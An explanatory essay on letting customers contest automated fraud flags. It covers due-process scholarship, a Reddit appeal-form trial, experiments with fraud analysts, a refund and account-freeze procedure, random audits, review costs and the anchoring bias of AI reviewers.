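Even where the law exempts fraud detection, a firm can usually choose to let customers challenge its decisions. Legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed ways to do this since 2008. Most proposals would give the customer notice, reasons and a human reviewer, and some would also give people a say in how firms build the software. Researchers have tested few of these ideas, but useful evidence comes from a trial of an appeal form on Reddit and two experiments with professional fraud analysts. A firm also needs a way to find mistakes that nobody appeals, and it can measure these with fairly little effort by checking a random sample of flagged cases.

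### From due process to contestable design

American constitutional law generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something important, such as welfare benefits. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that software was undermining both protections, and proposed several repairs:

- Agencies' software should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that a notice can give the real reasons.
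- Officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. They should also explain in writing how far they relied on the computer's answer.
- Agencies should test the software on invented cases written by independent experts, both before launch and whenever the policy changes.

Such tests might have caught the unlawful income limits that Colorado's benefits software may have applied to breast cancer patients. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Pasquale extended the argument to scoring systems. They argued that regulators should test these systems and that individuals should have a real opportunity to challenge decisions based on a wrong score.

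Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, alongside rules for the system as a whole. They classify such rights in two ways. A right can be a precise rule or an open-ended standard, and it can concentrate on procedure or on what the person is entitled to receive. In fraud cases, the four combinations could look like this:

| | Procedure | Entitlement |
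|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | The bank must answer within ten business days. | The seller must refund goods that the customer returns within 14 days. |
| Open-ended standard | The customer must get a fair chance to reply. | A listing in a fraud database must be proportionate. |

A good procedure needs both fixed rules and standards such as fairness. A customer can easily show that a bank missed a ten-day deadline, but the bank can meet the deadline with a worthless answer. A fairness standard lets a reviewer consider the individual, though two reviewers may disagree about what is fair.

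Other proposals start earlier, when the firm builds the system. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that firms should plan for challenges at every stage of a system's life. He also warns that the people who intervene can bring their own biases. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, adds that contesting a decision involves more than human intervention or a general objection to the result. By that standard, a customer has not been able to contest a refusal if an employee reviews it without reading the customer's reply.

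Alfrink and colleagues' "contestable AI by design" is the broadest of these. Their framework has five features, including explanations and requests for human review, and six development practices, such as involving affected people before launch. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) notes that nobody had validated the framework and that practitioners lacked examples to follow.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) prefers a much narrower meaning of contestability, the ability to change a past decision. Most of the Australian submissions examined in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also treated contesting as happening after a decision, like an appeal.

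Appealing a single decision is more useful than challenging the rule behind it to somebody who wants a refund this week. But winning the appeal may leave the faulty rule in place for everyone else. Bank of America refunded about 15,000 people who appealed before a court injunction stopped it from using its filter to decide reports. A firm therefore needs both an appeal process and a way to learn from it.

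### Evidence that should reverse a decision

The Retail Equation advises refused shoppers to return fewer and cheaper items. Computer scientists call this kind of advice recourse. It tells people how to get a better result next time and assumes that the original decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines contestability as the opposite case, in which the person believes the decision was wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it.

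A fraud flag can be wrong in two ways. Let *p(x)* be the true probability of fraud given a customer's details *x*, and let *τ* be the firm's threshold. A flag is "epistemically" correct if *p(x)* > *τ*, meaning the customer's true details justify it under the firm's own policy. It is "normatively" correct only if the customer committed fraud.

A flag on an honest parent who buys school shoes in three sizes can be correct in the first sense but wrong in the second.

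Freiesleben and colleagues identify three types of evidence that should persuade a firm to reverse a decision under its own principles:

- **Incorrect information.** The software counted 12 returns, but someone else made four of them.
- **Evidence the software did not consider.** A boarding pass explains why the customer used a new phone abroad.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The firm could have trained another model that worked just as well and cleared the customer.

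The third type is the least familiar. Developers make some choices arbitrarily when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 flag a customer while 30 do not. Whichever group is right, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her. This is a good reason for an employee to review her case before the bank freezes her account, although it doesn't prove that she is honest.

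Common explanation tools are less helpful. They show how a model's output changes when its inputs change slightly, which may reveal a mistake about someone similar to the customer without showing that the decision about this customer was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to rerun the model with corrected details. A fraudster could use this to find a payment that the model would approve, so a fraud system should offer it to the reviewer or an ombudsman rather than directly to the customer.

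### An appeal form tested on Reddit

Volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit can ban users from a forum, and must then handle their appeals. A banned user can write a one-sentence appeal, but the moderator may have to read months of old posts to judge it. In *AppealMod*, Atreja and colleagues (2023) built a system that has users do more of the work before a moderator reviews the appeal.

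When a banned user appealed, a bot sent them a form asking what they had done and why, which rule they had broken and how they would behave in future. The user also had to pick out acceptable comments from a list of five. Moderators saw the appeal only after the user finished the form, and a moderator always made the final decision.

The researchers tested the system on r/pics, a forum for pictures, from April to August 2022. They randomly assigned 880 users who appealed to the new form or the ordinary process:

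| | Ordinary process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, and the median time to complete it was under five minutes. Users whose first message looked promising were more likely to finish the form.

The difference between 48 and 42 successful appeals could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm. The true effect on the success rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. Since 11% of ordinary appeals succeeded, a fall of 5.5 points would halve the success rate.

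A shop or bank's fraud form should ask what happened and what could confirm it. Reddit's moderators were more likely to forgive users who apologised, but an honest customer has nothing to apologise for, so the form should not copy the questions put to Reddit users.

In the experiment's pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they did not know why the forum had banned them, even though the ban message had given a reason. Atreja and colleagues then changed the form so that users had to copy the reason into it first. A few other users had received ban messages with no reason, and the revised system sent them straight to a moderator. A fraud system could do the same for anyone who received no reasons.

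Other people never appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey in which 245 users had not appealed a platform's decision. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply.

### Whether the reviewer should see the score

A reviewer who sees a high fraud score may look for reasons to agree with it. Two experiments tested how a score affects fraud analysts and reached opposite results. The first is reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) and the second in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). Both experiments used the same three professionals, who reviewed real payments that were hard for an online retailer's model to classify.

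| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed in each condition | 200 | 500 |
| Share that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Correct decisions without the score | 62% | 76.6% |
| Correct decisions with the score | 51% | 82.2% |
| Honest payments refused without the score | 15.7% | 18.7% |
| Honest payments refused with the score | 19.6% | 12.0% |
| Average time without the score | 60 seconds | 79 seconds |
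| Average time with the score | 45 seconds | 51 seconds |

The later experiment is better evidence because it was larger, used the retailer's actual fraud rate and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. It suggests that hiding the score altogether could lead reviewers to refuse more honest customers. However, the analysts always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of their improvement when they had it. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time. The analysts caught only about half of the fraud, with or without the score.

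Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed the analysts which factors had influenced the score. These explanations made the analysts slower and more confident, but no more accurate. They performed similarly when the explanations were built from irrelevant details, such as the seconds on a payment's timestamp.

An appeal includes the customer's reply, which is new evidence that the original score cannot take into account. Neither experiment included such a reply. The order in which a reviewer sees information also matters. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, found that the summaries influenced people most when they came first and were negative.

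As a reasonable compromise, the reviewer can read the customer's account and the records, write down a provisional decision, and only then open the score. If the score changes the decision, the reviewer should explain why, as Citron proposed. This keeps any useful information in the score but does not remove the risk of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, counts abandoning a correct first judgment after seeing a wrong machine result as a form of that bias.

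The firm can measure how far reviewers defer to the software with a standard formula from research on advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (software's estimate − first estimate)

If a reviewer first puts the chance of fraud at 20%, sees the software's estimate of 80% and settles on 65%, the reviewer has moved 45 of the 60 percentage points toward the software's estimate, so the weight is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. A reviewer whose average weight is close to 1 is mostly repeating the software's estimate.

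### A procedure for a refused refund or frozen account

The following procedure combines these proposals with lessons from the cases. The time limits are suggestions.

| Step | What the firm does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Graded action | Asks for a passcode, photograph or receipt before refusing, and blocks only the suspect transaction if it can. | Apple locked an account after its owner tried to redeem one gift card. |
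| 2. Immediate notice | Tells the customer the same day that it suspects fraud and what it has blocked. | Vinted kept sellers under a hidden block for a month. |
| 3. Specific reasons | Identifies the transaction and the main facts that count against the customer. | Candace Koole received a form letter from Bank of America that she could not answer. |
| 4. Evidence | Accepts documents and a spoken or written account through a channel that works during a freeze. | Apple's system for sending files required a working account. |
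| 5. Human review | Gives the case to a trained employee who judges the evidence before seeing the score and can reverse the decision. | Bank of America rejected reports of theft that nobody had investigated. |
| 6. Deadline | Decides within two business days for a frozen account and five for a refund, or ten if it explains the delay. | C. B. M. waited three years for a ruling on Vinted's treatment of her data. |
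| 7. Interim access | Leaves undisputed money available, and pays provisional credit if it misses the deadline. | Koole could not use her account for 77 days. |
| 8. Correction | Removes the flag and any marker, corrects the training label and notifies every firm that received the accusation. | Santander had to remove a marker but did not have to tell other lenders. |
| 9. Compensation | Pays for losses and lost chances, plus a fixed sum for each day without access to money. | Mr K received nothing for the job offer he lost after Moneybarn's mistake. |

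Suppose a bank suspects that $1,800 of the $3,000 in an account came from a scam. It can hold the $1,800 and leave the customer $1,200 for food and rent. If a thief may have taken over the account, the bank should confirm the customer's identity before releasing any money. Where tipping-off rules apply, the bank may have to delay telling the customer about the hold and the reasons for it, but it does not have to delay the review.

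Step 8 requires the firm to record every recipient when it first shares a flag. Without that list, the customer has to guess which lenders saw the flag. The recipients should also reconsider any refusals that relied on the flag.

A fixed daily payment would spare customers from proving every small loss. At $20 a day, Koole would have received $1,540 for the freeze, and the bank would have had a reason to end it sooner. Customers with larger losses, such as those from an eviction, could still claim more.

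The reviewer should not work for the team that made the original decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends a separate internal appeals unit, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator as the next stage. It also says that the firm should not be able to choose which cases the reviewer hears, and that the reviewer must have access to the full record. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, also warns that adding a person to the process is not enough.

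### Whether explanations help fraudsters

Giving specific reasons for refusing a payment can help a thief. Suppose a fraud model looks at ten details of a payment and the thief changes one after each refusal. The thief could need ten attempts to find the detail that matters, but an explanation might reveal it after one. In Atreja and colleagues' study, a Reddit moderator had a similar concern about automated appeals, that people would work out the expected answers and repeat them.

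How much an explanation helps a thief depends on its type. An explanation that offers recourse, such as "The payment would have gone through from your usual phone", shows a thief what to try next. An explanation that gives the evidence, such as "The parcel you returned weighed 300 grams, and the shoes weigh 900", gives the customer something specific to dispute. It is less useful to a thief, who cannot change the weight of a parcel that has already arrived, although it does reveal that the shop weighs parcels.

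For the same reason, telling people how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested, may be riskier in a fraud case than describing the evidence. The bank in the refused-deposit example could reduce the risk by writing only to contact details it already held and keeping its exact points and threshold secret. It could also ask for evidence that is easy for an honest customer to get but hard for a thief to fake, such as confirmation from a landlord whom the bank contacts independently.

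Writing to known contact details does not protect a shop from a genuine customer who lies about a return. But the shop knows who that customer is and can compare their story with delivery records and earlier claims.

There is little public evidence on how much fraud increases when firms explain their decisions. A firm could find out by giving a random half of suitable customers detailed reasons and the other half shorter but still usable ones, then comparing later fraud and successful appeals. If detailed reasons caused $5,000 of extra fraud but helped 500 honest people recover $50 each, the firm could weigh that loss against the $25,000 recovered. Without such a test, it is unclear whether withholding details for "security reasons" prevents fraud or only reduces complaints to the firm.

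### Measuring the mistakes that nobody appeals against

A low number of successful appeals can be badly misleading as evidence that a firm's decisions are sound, though firms often use it that way. The retailer from the first section flagged 27,800 returns, of which 19,800 were honest. Suppose it refuses every flagged return, a tenth of the honest customers appeal, and all of them win. The retailer reverses only 7% of its flags (1,980 decisions), although 71% of the flags were wrong.

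The success rate of appeals is also misleading. If 400 fraudsters appeal and lose, customers win 1,980 of 2,380 appeals, or 83%. Whether the retailer published 7% or 83%, the public could not work out from that figure how often it flagged an honest person.

A random audit can. The retailer picks 400 of the 27,800 flagged returns by lottery and investigates each one thoroughly, whether or not the customer has appealed. On average, it would find that about 285 were honest, or 71%. The margin of error for an estimated share *p* and a sample of *n* cases is roughly:

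margin of error = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

If 285 of 400 sampled flags were wrong, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, so the retailer could be fairly confident that between 67% and 76% of its flags were wrong. A sample of 100 would give a margin of about 9 points, and a sample of 1,600 about 2.

The lottery matters because customers who appeal differ from those who don't. The retailer must also avoid treating customers who don't respond as fraudsters. If it finds 250 honest customers and 100 fraudsters but cannot settle the other 50 cases, it should report that between 62.5% and 75% of the flags were wrong. It will settle more cases if it pays the selected customers first and makes clear that the audit cannot count against them.

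This audit would not find fraud that the system missed. For that, the retailer needs a separate sample of unflagged returns. This sample has to be much larger because only about 0.2% of unflagged returns are fraudulent, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about 21 fraudulent returns.

The retailer should use both samples to train its next model. If it uses only successful appeals, the model will learn to recognise honest people who appeal but will keep flagging similar people who don't.

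### The cost of reviews

In this example, the average refund is $50. Each appeal takes 20 minutes to review and staff cost $45 an hour, so a review costs $15. The table compares results at the retailer's original appeal rate with results under a more accessible process that half of the honest customers use. In both cases, every honest appeal succeeds, and so does one in ten appeals by fraudsters.

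| | A tenth of honest customers appeal | Half of honest customers appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Successful honest appeals | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Appeals by fraudsters | 400 | 4,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $35,700 | $208,500 |
| Refunds paid to honest customers | $99,000 | $495,000 |
| Refunds paid to fraudsters | $2,000 | $20,000 |

Some fraudsters in this example win their appeals, but even in the second column, the retailer still blocks 7,600 of the 8,000 frauds it first caught. The reviews and the extra fraud together cost about 23 cents for each of the million returns.

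The retailer's own policy entitled honest customers to their refunds, so these refunds are not a cost of the appeal process in the same sense. But they do affect the retailer's incentives. Before any appeals, the system stops $400,000 of fraud and withholds $990,000 from honest customers, who are left with goods they don't want. A manager who looks only at refund spending may see both sums as savings.

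The audit would cost $18,000 if each of the 400 investigations took an hour. The retailer might also learn from it that a higher threshold is a better remedy than appeals. Raising the threshold to the higher level in the first section would spare 16,830 honest customers and let through 3,000 more frauds, at a cost of $150,000. This would help more people than the accessible appeal process, for less money, and without requiring them to fill in a form. The remaining 2,970 flagged customers would still need a way to appeal.

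Citron made a similar point about the test American courts use to decide how much procedure the government owes someone, which weighs the benefit of extra safeguards against their cost. Finding a fault in a computer system is expensive for a single case, but correcting it can prevent thousands of later mistakes, so a court that considers only the case before it will undervalue the investigation.

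For a small refund, a review may cost more than the sum in dispute, so it is often sensible to pay without one. In the first column of the table, 17% of the appeals come from fraudsters. Paying a $50 refund without a review would therefore lose an average of $8.40, while a review would cost $15 even if it caught every fraud. At that rate, the retailer should pay any appeal for less than about $89 without a review.

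More fraudsters would appeal if they knew that the retailer paid small appeals automatically. The retailer could limit each customer to one automatic payment a year and still review a random fifth of small appeals. A small refund can also lead to a large harm, such as a ban or a marker in a shared database, so the retailer should not use the size of the refund to decide whether to review such penalties.

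### Appeals and evidence written by AI

The Reddit experiment took place before chatbots could write a convincing appeal in seconds. Its form discouraged insincere users partly by asking them to write answers in their own words. A longer form would no longer deter a fraudster with a chatbot, but it would still put off honest people who are busy or write poorly.

But a firm can prevent AI from creating unlimited appeals by accepting only one for each real refusal. If all 8,000 flagged fraudsters and half of the flagged honest customers appealed, the retailer would have to review 17,900 cases at a cost of $268,500. Fraudsters could make more false claims to get more refusals, but the firm could group appeals from the same device or delivery address. It should not reject appeals just because they share wording, since honest customers may use the same chatbot or a template from a consumer group.

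AI can fake receipts and bank statements as well as photographs of damage, so the reviewer should check the details in a document before relying on them. A shop can look up the date and till number on a receipt. A bank can phone a landlord to confirm a deposit, as long as it does not take the phone number from the document.

These checks can go wrong too, as Virgin Money's first check of a landlord's bank statement did. If a check goes against the customer, the firm should tell them the result and let them suggest another source before accusing them. People without formal paperwork need an alternative, such as a phone call or a branch visit.

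### What AI reviewers could do

AI could make reviews much cheaper by putting the documents in order, translating a customer's letter, comparing dates and listing the facts still in dispute. A second AI system could argue the customer's side. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) proposes letting automated systems, as well as people, contest a decision.

An earlier tool, Algocate, produced evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it hard to use in practice because somebody has to write all the decision rules in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument. A language model can be used without that work, but its judgments are less predictable.

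Language models can also defer to an earlier decision, as people do. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to grade 20 texts. In some trials the models also saw a note giving a low previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random. Seven of the eight gave lower grades on average when they saw the note. The share of texts that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. The note also described each text as a revision, so the score may not explain the whole effect.

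In a separate test on a company's classification data, an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgments into errors. Telling the model to ignore the earlier result improved its accuracy in this test but did not remove the effect. Newer models may do better, but a firm would need to test them on its own cases.

A firm can hide the fraud score from an AI reviewer by leaving it out of the case material. It can also run the review twice, with and without the score, and send the case to an employee if the answers differ. Running both reviews would cost little and help find decisions that depend heavily on the original flag.

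AI could safely approve many small appeals when the records support the customer, as long as the firm audits some of the approvals. AI should not make the final decision on a refusal that could leave someone without money or put them in a shared fraud database. Under the GDPR, having a second piece of software review a solely automated decision would not satisfy the customer's right to human intervention.

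A person would still need to decide whether to believe an account that no record can confirm, whether an unusual pattern has an innocent explanation, and whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the harm. The parent with the three pairs of shoes may have no document that explains the returns, but can describe the children's feet to an employee with the authority to approve the refund.
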